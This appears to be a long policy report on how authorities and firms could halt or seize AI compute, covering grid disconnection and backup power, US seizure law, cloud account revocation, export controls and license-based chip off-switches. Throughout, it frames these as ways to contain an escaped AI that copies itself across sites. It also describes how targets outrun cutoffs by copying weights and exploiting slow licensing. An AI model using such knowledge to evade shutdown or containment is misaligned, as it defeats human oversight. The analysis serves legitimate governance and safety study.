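Data centers in Northern Virginia have switched to backup power in large groups several times. In July 2024, equipment on a transmission line failed, and 60 data centers drawing 1,500 megawatts switched to backup generators at once, according to a North American Electric Reliability Corporation incident report cited by Quartz. In February 2025, about 40 more did the same when a high-voltage line malfunctioned, according to a Wall Street Journal report that alchristie reposted in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*. Many data centers have equipment that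 detects grid disturbances and automatically switches the site to its own power supply. A utility that cut the power would trigger the same response.

Backup power can last long enough to make a power cut useless in an emergency. In *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, bobgottlieb cites Virginia's environmental agency in recounting that data centers ran on backup power for several days after a substation fire in Loudoun County in the summer of 2025. Officials could stop fuel deliveries and wait for the tanks to empty, but an AI system could copy itself many times before then. A company facing the same tactic would have a few days to get to court before it was in serious trouble.

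During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centers to use their backup generators so that residents could have more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*, 2026). The data centers were meant to keep working after they left the grid.

A grid cutoff would barely affect some planned data centers. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that will get most of their electricity from plants on site. To stop one, officials would have to shut down the plant or its fuel supply, and then the backup generators. A small off-grid data center in Virginia ran on diesel when it lost its gas turbines for 24 hours in July.

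A large cutoff could also harm people who have nothing to do with AI. Grid operators must keep supply and demand in balance, and a sudden fall in demand can make power plants fail. The 2024 and 2025 episodes each removed less than 2,000 megawatts of demand from PJM, the grid operator whose market covers 13 states. Mike Bryson, its senior vice president of operations, said he worried about a loss of 3,000 or 5,000. In 2026, PJM lost 3,000 megawatts of data center demand within seconds, according to Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. Owens (2026), in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, wants reliability policy to address these sudden drops. A government that disconnected all of a big developer's sites at once could cause the same shock. Disconnecting them one at a time would be safer for the grid but would warn the target.

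### Why the law is slow, and whom that protects

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly cut power to an escaped AI system under current law. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the rules for the grid were not written for the sudden, urgent disconnection of an industrial site, or for events inside a computing facility that endanger people thousands of miles away. Authorities might eventually get a court order, but the system could copy itself while they waited.

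Authority over electricity is also divided. *The President and the Power Grid*, a law review article, describes how Congress had a relatively technocratic federal commission structure power markets, under the constraints of administrative law, and left the states substantial authority over power plants. It also describes an Energy Department order that departed significantly from this division. An administration may therefore try to act before its authority is settled.

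The same gap in the law protects a company that officials dislike. Officials who wanted to cut its power suddenly would probably have to persuade a judge while the company's generators kept running. A competitor would be in an even weaker position because it has no authority to order a utility to disconnect anyone.

This protection covers only sudden disconnection. In July, New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, a planned 2.5-gigawatt campus that is part of Oracle and OpenAI's Stargate program. Axios reports that the setback could contribute to a delay of years. There is no sign that the official wanted to weaken OpenAI, but an official who did could make the same kind of decision. A delay of years would hurt a developer in a close race much more than a day without power.

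This legal protection may also disappear when people fear a catastrophe. Colgan and colleagues leave aside a civilizational emergency because officials might then quickly disregard the legal obstacles. An official who could persuade others that such an emergency had arrived would face fewer obstacles, even if the claim were false.

In their view, current policy proposals do little to close the gap because they focus on who should decide to stop a system rather than how to stop it. The shutdown bills, for instance, rely on the company to disable its own model. Congress could instead let officials disconnect a site within an hour. That would help against the system in the Brown example if the law also dealt with backup power, but it would remove much of the protection that slow procedures now give a disfavored company.

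### How seizing differs from halting

Suppose developers A, B and C have 50, 30 and 20 units of compute. A can halt or seize B's compute but leaves C alone.

| | A's working compute | B's | C's | A's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50% | 20% |
| A halts B | 50 | 0 | 20 | 71% | 29% |
| A seizes B's compute | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80% | 20% |

Halting B raises A's share to 50/70, or 71 percent, although A has no more compute than before. Seizing B's compute raises it to 80/100, or 80 percent. The choice makes a bigger difference to A's lead over C, which stays at two and a half times C's compute after a halt but rises to four times after a seizure. C therefore gains from a halt, at least until A turns on C, and has good reason to resist a seizure.

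The 80 percent figure holds only if A can use everything it takes. If only half of B's compute works for A, A has 65 of the 85 working units, or 76 percent. If none of it works, the seizure has the same effect as a halt. The figures also leave out model weights, which could matter more than the chips if B's model is better than A's.

A halt is easier to undo than a seizure, because A's share goes back to 50 percent as soon as B restarts. A seizure is only partly reversible, since A can return B's chips but may keep a copy of B's weights.

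### What a taker needs, and what the owner can lock

Chips are the easiest asset for whoever seizes a data center to use, because the new holder can often erase them and install its own software. Model weights can save the new holder the cost of a training run, but the original owner may well have other copies and still be able to use the model. Running workloads, such as a customer's service or a half-finished training run, are the most likely to break because they depend on accounts and connections that the old owner supplied.

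Whoever seizes a data center also needs administrator credentials, the software that divides a job among thousands of chips, and people who know the site's power, cooling and network. Without these, they may not be able to run the machines. The owner's engineers could help, but they might refuse or leave.

The owner can make a takeover less useful in advance by storing the weights in encrypted form and keeping the key in another country. The chips need a decrypted copy while the model is running, but that copy normally sits in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Cutting the power is therefore a good way to halt the model, but someone who wants the weights may need to keep the machines on.

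Stronger locks are possible with "Confidential Computing", a protected environment on Nvidia's GPUs that could let only approved code run and hide the data from others. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss it as a way for countries to check each other's models without seeing their secrets. They warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state, the kind of attacker most likely to seize a data center.

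They also discuss secure processors that would sit alongside AI chips, possibly in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. They think one version could probably be designed and tested in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. If B had such enclosures and they worked, A would have 71 percent of working compute instead of 80 after trying to take B's chips by tampering with them. These defenses are more useful against a foreign government or a thief than against a US court order, because an owner in the United States who wiped machines in defiance of the order could face prosecution.

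### Legal routes to seizure in the United States

Colgan and colleagues think that going to court is the realistic way to get a shutdown if private firms don't act voluntarily. A judge can also issue a warrant to seize servers that hold evidence of a crime, and prosecutors can ask for the forfeiture of property used in certain crimes. In the Brown example, a few hundred break-ins would give investigators strong grounds for a warrant. A judge can sign one within hours, but it must describe what the agents may take, and it doesn't entitle the government to run the model for its own purposes.

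Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, even a competitor can ask a federal judge to order a seizure of property, without warning the target, to stop a stolen trade secret from spreading. The judge can grant the request only in extraordinary circumstances. The court must normally hold a hearing within seven days, and the target can claim damages for a wrongful seizure. A company could use the procedure to disrupt a rival for a week, but it would not get the rival's model weights, because the court keeps the seized material.

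Emergency economic powers mostly apply to foreign property. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. Blocking freezes an asset but leaves it with its owner, so it is closer to halting a data center than to seizing it. The president may confiscate property under the Act only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners who took part in the hostilities or attack or aided them. The president could use the Act to freeze a Chinese company's data center in Virginia, but using it against a wholly American developer would be much harder to defend.

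The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require an American company to accept government contracts and perform them before its other work. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. The government might use the Act to claim time on a cloud company's chips, which would leave less for the company's other customers. The company would keep its chips and model weights. The original Act also let the government requisition property outright, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953.

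In a public statement on February 26, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to use the Act to force the removal of safeguards from the company's model. He called this inconsistent with the Pentagon's simultaneous threat to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, since one threat treated the model as essential to national security and the other treated it as a danger. In his public ultimatum that week, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell mentioned ending the partnership and the supply-chain designation, but not the Act. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. The government then made the designation but did not invoke the Act, so no court had to decide whether the Act can make a developer alter its model.

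Wartime powers go further. The Selective Service Act lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to fill certain orders for the armed forces, though it refers to "articles or materials", and a court might not count computing services or model weights as either. Under the Communications Act, the president can close or take control of facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a state or threat of war. It is unclear whether an AI data center is such a facility. The government would owe compensation in either case, as the Fifth Amendment requires when the government takes private property for public use, but there is no agreed way to price the weights of a leading model.

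If no statute fits, a president might claim that the emergency itself gives the power to seize a data center. The Supreme Court rejected such a claim in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The government needed the existing managers, so it told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills on its behalf. The Court ruled 6–3 that the president could not do this without authority from Congress. The Defense Production Act still had its requisition power then, but the government had called that procedure too cumbersome for the crisis.

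*Youngstown* is a strong barrier to seizing an American developer's data centers by presidential order. Yet the government held the steel mills, at least formally, for most of the 55 days between Truman's order and the Supreme Court's ruling. The owners could get their mills back intact. A developer that won the same case today would get its machines back, but officials could have copied its model weights by then, and the court would have no reliable way to find every copy.

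### Data centers abroad

The state that hosts a data center can send in police, replace the managers or forbid the owner to remove the machines. If the data center is outside the US, US courts can't send marshals there. International law generally allows a state to expropriate foreign property for a public purpose if it pays compensation, and an owner who objects may spend years in arbitration.

Such a takeover may give a state only partial control, as a Dutch case shows. In September 2025 the Netherlands used a law from 1952 to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of basic chips. The order had no force at Nexperia's plant in China, which packaged much of the company's output. China restricted exports from that plant, car makers ran short of parts, and the Dutch minister suspended the order in November. A host state that seized an AI data center would have a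 similar problem if the software, the keys or the spare parts came from the owner's country.

A state with no authority over a data center can still attack it. On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began striking Iran, drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centers, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. These attacks were part of an ordinary war, but the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that governments should be willing to bomb data centers that violate an international ban on advanced AI.

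AWS divides each region into zones with separate buildings, power and cooling, so that the region can keep running if it loses one. The drones knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates. The third stayed up, though the damage affected some of its services (Goel, 2026, *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*). The Bahrain region lost one zone after a nearby explosion. Several large Emirati banks, two payments firms and the delivery company Careem reported disruptions. Water from the fire-suppression systems caused some of the damage.

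The effects lasted much longer than those of a power cut would have. On September 15, AWS announced that it could not restore resources and data held only in one of the Emirati zones, as Haranas reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). By then AWS had effectively taken the whole Bahrain region offline because of damage to several zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) describes permanent losses of customer data in both countries.

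The strikes seem to have hurt civilian services more than their stated target. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosts US military work there, and AWS declined to comment on that claim. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said that classified government work stays in facilities inside the United States, but that the strikes might have affected contractors' data. Customers who kept copies in other regions could move their work, as AWS urged. A developer with a spare copy of its model's weights could do the same if it found enough chips. That could be difficult, because demand for AI compute exceeds supply, according to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026).

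## Revoking access to cloud computing and hosted models

A cloud provider can cut off one customer while its machines keep running for everyone else. It doesn't need a warrant or a utility's cooperation, because it controls both the hardware and the accounts. Many AI companies rent chips from cloud providers, and many more send requests to models that another developer hosts. Losing rented chips can stop a training run, while losing access to a hosted model is usually a nuisance. Since November 2026 the US government has claimed the power to stop data centers abroad from providing large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

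### How a provider cuts off a customer

The provider first has to know who the customer is. It can check the account name, payment details and IP addresses, but these may not reveal who owns a company, and a reseller may stand between the provider and the real user. Finding out can take years. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 into Megaspeed, a Singapore firm it suspects of diverting Nvidia's chips to China. Nvidia put the firm on its no-sell list in June 2025, and US agencies were still investigating in November 2026.

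Once the provider has found the account, the rest can be quick:

1. It suspends the account, so that nobody can sign in or start new machines.
2. It revokes the account's credentials, including passwords and *API keys*, the secret codes with which programs identify themselves. Access tokens that it has already issued may keep working for a while; Microsoft's normally last 60 to 90 minutes.
3. It stops the machines that are already running, since blocking sign-ins doesn't by itself end a job.
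4. It refuses new accounts with the same owner or payment details. It may also block a whole country, though users can disguise their location.
5. After a waiting period, it deletes the customer's stored data, including any model weights. Amazon does this 90 days after a customer closes an account.

The third step matters most against a rogue AI, and the provider would also have to find any accounts the system had opened under other names. The first step may be enough against a company, because the company can't reach its files even though they still exist. If it has no other copy of its weights, it can't run its model anywhere.

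### What the customer loses

A company that rents raw compute runs its own software and weights on the provider's chips. If it loses access to the chips during a training run, the training stops. Developers regularly save *checkpoints*, copies of the partly trained model, so the company can resume elsewhere if it kept one outside the provider's storage and can find enough chips.

A company that loses access to a hosted model keeps its own chips and weights, and after some changes to its software it can usually send the same requests to another developer's model. But it loses any version it had *fine-tuned*, or trained further on its own examples, because the developer normally keeps those weights.

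A rival developer may also lose a source of training data. In *distillation*, a developer trains its model on another model's answers. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had done this with OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026).

### Cutoffs under sanctions

Providers have cut customers off to comply with sanctions, to enforce their terms of service and to keep their products from competitors. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, mainly because the Russian company Rosneft owned 49.13 percent of it (WorldECR, 2025). Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara. The refiner lost email and Teams messaging and complained that it could not reach its own data despite fully paid licenses, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara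 co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). Nayara turned to Rediff, an Indian internet company, for temporary communications (Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*).

Nayara also sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored everything on July 30, just before the hearing. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* dates the cutoff to Monday, July 28, so it would have lasted two days. Particle.news' *Microsoft Restores Services to Nayara Energy Ahead of Delhi High Court Hearing* puts the start around July 22. Nayara said its data were intact. The court closed the case but left Nayara free to return if the problem recurred.

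None of these reports mentions an EU official telling Microsoft to disconnect Nayara. Microsoft seems to have decided for itself what the sanctions required. *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (Lokmat Times, 2025) reports that it was still discussing the matter with the EU after restoring the services. A government may therefore get a cutoff just by putting a company on a sanctions list, because providers are afraid of breaking the rules, and the cutoff may be broader than the government wanted.

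The facts are less clear in the case of Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The United States imposed sanctions on him in February 2025, and in May the Associated Press reported that he had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss service. Microsoft acknowledged that Khan had been disconnected but denied that it had ever stopped serving the court. Both statements could be true if the court itself closed the account, perhaps under pressure. By the end of October the court was planning to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source product.

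### Cutoffs for breaking the provider's terms

On August 6, 2025, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit, Unit 8200, was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review nine days later and pointed out that its standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. In late September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled a set of services to the unit (Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). The cutoff, which no government had ordered, included some cloud storage and AI services.

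Microsoft's cutoff came too late to do much damage. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the calls out of the company's Dutch data center within days of the newspaper's report, and sources said it planned to move them to Amazon's cloud, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Israeli officials quoted by Lawfare said the unit had expected the cutoff and backed up its data. They had an obvious reason to play down the harm, but the unit did have seven weeks before the cutoff, which was enough time to copy its files.

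Parler, a social network popular with Trump supporters, had much less warning. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting it with about a day's notice because Parler had failed to remove violent posts. Other companies were reluctant to take Parler on, and it stayed offline for about five weeks, during which a judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler's experience is probably a better guide than Nayara's to what would happen to an AI company that relied on one cloud provider and couldn't find another.

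### Cutoffs between competitors

AI developers have refused to serve rivals several times, usually citing security or broken terms among their reasons. In June 2025, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, a coding tool, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. In August, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI itself. Anthropic said OpenAI's staff had used Claude in breach of terms that forbid building competing products, but that it would still allow access for safety comparisons. OpenAI released GPT-5 six days after the report, so losing access didn't visibly delay the release.

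In September 2025 Anthropic barred any company that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from China or other unsupported regions from using its services, wherever the company operates. Its earlier restrictions relied mainly on location, which let a Chinese firm's foreign subsidiary become a customer. Anthropic's main reasons were that Chinese law could force such firms to share data with the government and that the firms could use distillation to catch up with American developers. The second reason concerns competition as well as security. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, promptly offered Claude's customers help switching to its own model.

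The largest dispute so far ended without the threatened cutoff. On August 14, 2026, SpaceX, which owns xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of the company behind Cursor, another coding tool. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would withdraw its models from Cursor on November 12. Its contract let it cancel after a change of control, and OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not trust Musk's companies to respect its terms. Given Musk's admission about distillation, this concern was more than a pretext. But OpenAI was also withholding its product from a direct competitor, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

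Cursor had good alternatives. Its chief executive said that OpenAI's models served about 5 percent of its user traffic, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, and users could still reach those models with their own API keys or through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. OpenAI's rival Anthropic promised more compute for Claude in Cursor, Engadget reported.

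OpenAI let the November deadline pass. On December 2 it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool, now called Grok Build, and adds stronger protections for how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The main loss in the meantime was probably access to new models, which OpenAI had said it would withhold.

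A developer that rents compute from a rival is in a weaker position than Cursor was. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for data center capacity. SpaceX would lose that revenue if it cut Anthropic off, but Anthropic would have far more trouble replacing the capacity than Cursor would have had replacing 5 percent of its traffic.

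### How a government can require a cutoff

Sanctions and export controls are two legal routes to revoking access. An American company generally may not serve a person whom the US government has blocked, and EU sanctions bind companies for the business they do in the EU. The Commerce Department used export controls in its June letter to Anthropic. For years, though, export controls had a large gap for rented chips.

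The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held that renting out computing capacity is not an export, because the provider doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology. So Chinese companies that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips rented them in Malaysia and neighboring countries. The Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) would let BIS require licenses for remote access and punish violations, as it does for physical exports. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). As of mid-November, the Senate had not passed it. If the Senate doesn't act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

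BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access on November 15, and it took effect four days later. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, anyone supplying advanced chips now needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide a large amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries. The rule applies worldwide.

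BIS sets the threshold in *total processing performance* (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The threshold of 12 million equals about 758 H100s. TechCrunch's estimate was about 750, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Meta used more than 16,000 H100s to train its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, so 750 is far too few for a leading training run even in that year.

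BIS adds together data centers that share resources and work as one, so a Chinese company trying to stay under the threshold by renting a few hundred chips in each of many places would have to keep those sites separate. The rule should therefore obstruct large training runs, which need closely linked chips, more than inference, which can be spread over unconnected sites. An exception for systems that only recommend products or content should spare some of the ordinary business of online shops and social networks.

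The rule covers some hosted models too. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a license is also required when someone uses the compute to train or supply models for the restricted companies. A Chinese firm may therefore be unable to avoid the rule by having a foreign company run the model for it.

Export controls can also affect chips already in place. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an owner may need a new authorization if a data center starts using its chips for restricted customers. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Washington can't directly suspend an account at a Malaysian data center, but it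 can threaten to cut off the next shipment of chips. This threat is stronger against an operator that wants to expand than against one that already has all the chips it needs.

An official who wanted to single out one company would be helped by BIS's power to notify an individual supplier that it needs a license for particular items, without changing the rule for anyone else. BIS also claims that some of these rentals have been illegal since October 2023, a claim that The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks as a surprise to the companies involved. If that claim holds up, officials could also choose which of many past deals to punish.

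The BIS rule on remote access to advanced AI chips may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the legal authority for the whole rule, since the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The firm also notes that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licenses would lift. A data center operator might win in court on these points, but many would rather drop a customer than sue the agency that controls their supply of chips.

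Nvidia has already begun to enforce limits on Chinese firms' access to computing. It will no longer sell to buyers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. A Chinese company could therefore lose access to rented GPUs even if a court later struck the rule down.

### How quickly a customer can move

A cloud customer can copy a model quickly. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A connection carrying 10 billion bits per second can copy it in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. A checkpoint from the middle of training may be several times larger and take a few hours. Unit 8200's archive, which *The Guardian* put at up to 8,000 terabytes, would take 74 days over the same connection, so the unit must have had a much faster one if it moved everything within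 days. The customer has to finish copying before the provider suspends the account, so advance notice is very valuable.

Chips are the hardest part to replace. A customer that loses access to them has to find others with enough memory and fast enough links between them, adapt its software and perhaps sign a contract lasting years. The new US rule makes this harder than an ordinary cutoff would because it covers the same kinds of chips at every provider, so moving from one Malaysian company to another doesn't help.

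The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October that about 24 percent of China's compute would be remote by the end of 2026 and 31 percent a year later, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. If Chinese developers lost all of the 24 percent, and the loss fell evenly on everyone, a 90-day training run would take about 118 days (90/0.76). That delay would be painful in a close race, but China would still have three quarters of its compute. A company that rented most of its best chips abroad would suffer much more.

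Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs* reported that Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models. Alibaba warned that the rule might affect its data center plans abroad. Lenders have also become nervous. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, relays a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion, for projects serving Chinese companies, are delayed or lack lenders. There were no reports of cancelled deals. These are early reactions to a rule whose 90-day period has not yet run out, and they don't show how much compute Chinese companies will lose.

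Some of those companies will look for ways around the rule. They can apply for licenses, use the 76 percent of compute that isn't remote, or buy more Chinese chips, such as Alibaba's new Zhenwu V900. They can also hide behind intermediaries, as Megaspeed's case suggests. Cutting off rented compute would hurt them most in the months before these substitutes are ready.

### Europe's attempt to depend less on American clouds

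Europeans worry that they could lose access next, especially since the Khan affair. So far they have had more success replacing office software than replacing the big clouds. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving more than 40,000 email accounts from Microsoft to open-source software in October 2025. The work took about six months, which is quick for a government but would be very slow after a sudden cutoff.

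European cloud companies are still small. Synergy Research Group estimated in July 2025 that they held about 15 percent of their home market, down from 29 percent in 2017, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about 70 percent. Gaia-X, a project that Germany and France announced in 2019, has produced common standards but no large European cloud. In October 2025 the European Commission invited bids to supply EU institutions with independent cloud services, and in April 2026 it chose four groups of suppliers. The contracts are worth up to €180 million over six years, or €30 million a year, whereas Alibaba spent $7.6 billion on capital projects in one quarter of 2026.

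American companies have tried to reassure their European customers. Microsoft promised in April 2025 to fight in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland. Amazon opened a separate "sovereign" cloud in Germany in January 2026. Both steps could give customers time to move, but the parent companies are still subject to American law and would have to obey any order the courts upheld.

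Buying from a European provider would protect a customer from that kind of order, but not from a shortage of chips. JUPITER, Europe's most powerful supercomputer, is in Germany and belongs to a European public body, but it runs on about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

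## Switches built into AI chips

Cloud providers can cut off only the customers who use their machines. JUPITER's owner bought its chips, so the computer can run without an account at an American company. A switch inside the chips would end that independence, because they would need someone's continuing permission to work, wherever they were and whoever owned them. Engineers have published several designs for such switches. No chip maker has announced an AI chip that an outsider could shut down against its owner's wishes, but fear of such a chip already figures in the dispute between the United States and China over Nvidia's products.

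### A permission that expires

An owner could easily defeat a chip that shuts down on command by blocking the command. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that expires, such as an operating license. An owner who blocked messages to the chip would also block license renewals, so the chip would shut down when its license expired.

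Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, sets out how such a license could work:

1. The chip generates a new random number.
2. The owner sends that number to the license issuer, over the internet or, if necessary, on a storage device that somebody carries.
3. The issuer signs a license for that number with a secret key.
4. The chip checks the signature with the matching public key and adds to its usage allowance.

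The chip uses up the allowance as it works and stops when none is left. An owner can't reuse an old license, because each one works with only one random number. Petrie leaves open who would issue the licenses, but mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement.

The quickest way to introduce licenses would be through *firmware*, low-level code that runs on the chip and usually needs the manufacturer's signature. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that new firmware might make existing AI chips depend on occasional authorization from the manufacturer or a regulator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND scheme in which a chip without a license would fall to 1 percent of its normal performance. The RAND researchers compared it to Intel On Demand, a commercial service that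 unlocks features of a processor the customer already has.

Firmware is also the weakest place for a license check. Chips such as Nvidia's H100 can already verify that their firmware is genuine, but Nvidia designed those protections for cloud computing, where the attacker is usually another customer. They don't protect the chip against a skilled attacker with physical access to it. An owner who expects the license check could also decline to install the update that adds it.

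### Thousands of locks on one chip

To give an attacker too many targets, Petrie would scatter thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, across the chip. Each block checks licenses independently and controls a small piece of essential work, such as adding numbers or routing data. Without a license the blocks stop doing that work, and the chip's results become useless. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

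An attacker has to disable every block to defeat the switch, just as defenders have to stop every copy of an escaped AI, and a small chance of failure each time adds up. If an attacker has a 99% chance of disabling any one block without damaging the chip, the chance of disabling 1,000 blocks is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. But this assumes that the blocks fail independently. A flaw in a shared design would affect all of them, and a thief who stole the issuer's secret key could sign any number of licenses. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several block designs on each chip and using different keys for different batches of chips.

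Adding more blocks also makes a chip more likely to lock out its rightful owner by mistake. If each block wrongly refused a valid license in one of every million chips, putting 10,000 blocks on each chip would disable about 1 percent of chips. Petrie thinks manufacturers can manage this risk as they do with other chip components.

The issuer's key creates a larger danger, because if someone destroyed every copy, no one could issue another license and all the chips would stop permanently. An enemy could use this to disarm everyone who depended on that issuer without touching a data center. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in different places and requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone could use the key. He would also fix the public key in the circuit at the factory to prevent later tampering, but a buyer then couldn't switch to another issuer if relations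 with the first one broke down.

Nobody has yet shown a working chip of this kind. Ansari's survey of 20 hardware mechanisms lists embedded off-switches among those that still need research and development. He suspects that 40,000 transistors per block is too few once designers add protection against known physical attacks. He also doubts that even a state could afford to alter thousands of finished chips one at a time. A state might do better to sabotage the design or the factory, since one hidden flaw would then reach a whole production run.

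### How fast a refusal works

Suppose licenses last *L* days and renewals are spread evenly over time. If the issuer stops renewing them, each chip has between zero and *L* days left. Chips stop after *L*/2 days on average, and the last one stops after *L* days. The share still running after *t* days is 1 − *t*/*L*.

The published designs imply very different values of *L*. In one calculation, Petrie assumes two licenses a day for each block. Elsewhere he suggests licenses that last days, so that chips keep working during a network failure, and monthly licenses for blocks that don't use cryptography. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install new firmware every three months.

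| License length | Average time to stop | Last chip stops | Share still running after one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours | 0% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 86% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 97% |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 99% |

Containing an escaped AI requires stopping every chip it could run on. Thirty-day licenses would give it a month to find somewhere else to run, so an issuer worried about escape would want licenses that last hours.

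A coercer can do damage much sooner. In a cluster of 10,000 chips with 30-day licenses, the first license lapses after about four minutes, and about 333 lapse each day. The chips in a training run are closely linked, so the developer would have to keep rearranging the work around the missing ones. With 12-hour licenses, the whole cluster would stop within half a day, while the House kill switch bill gives the Secretary of Homeland Security five days just to answer a company's petition. Licenses short enough for containment therefore also let their issuer carry out a threat fastest.

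Two features of Petrie's design change these times. The allowance counts operations rather than days, so an owner could stretch a license by running the chip slowly. It also resets to zero whenever the chip loses power, so an issuer who could cut the electricity as well as refuse licenses would not have to wait for the current license to run out, provided the backup power also failed.

### Checking where a chip is

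Location checks are closer to use than any of these off-switches. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge and times how long the chip takes to return a signature that proves its identity. The signals can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers away. A chip that responds that quickly to a server in Kuala Lumpur cannot be in mainland China.

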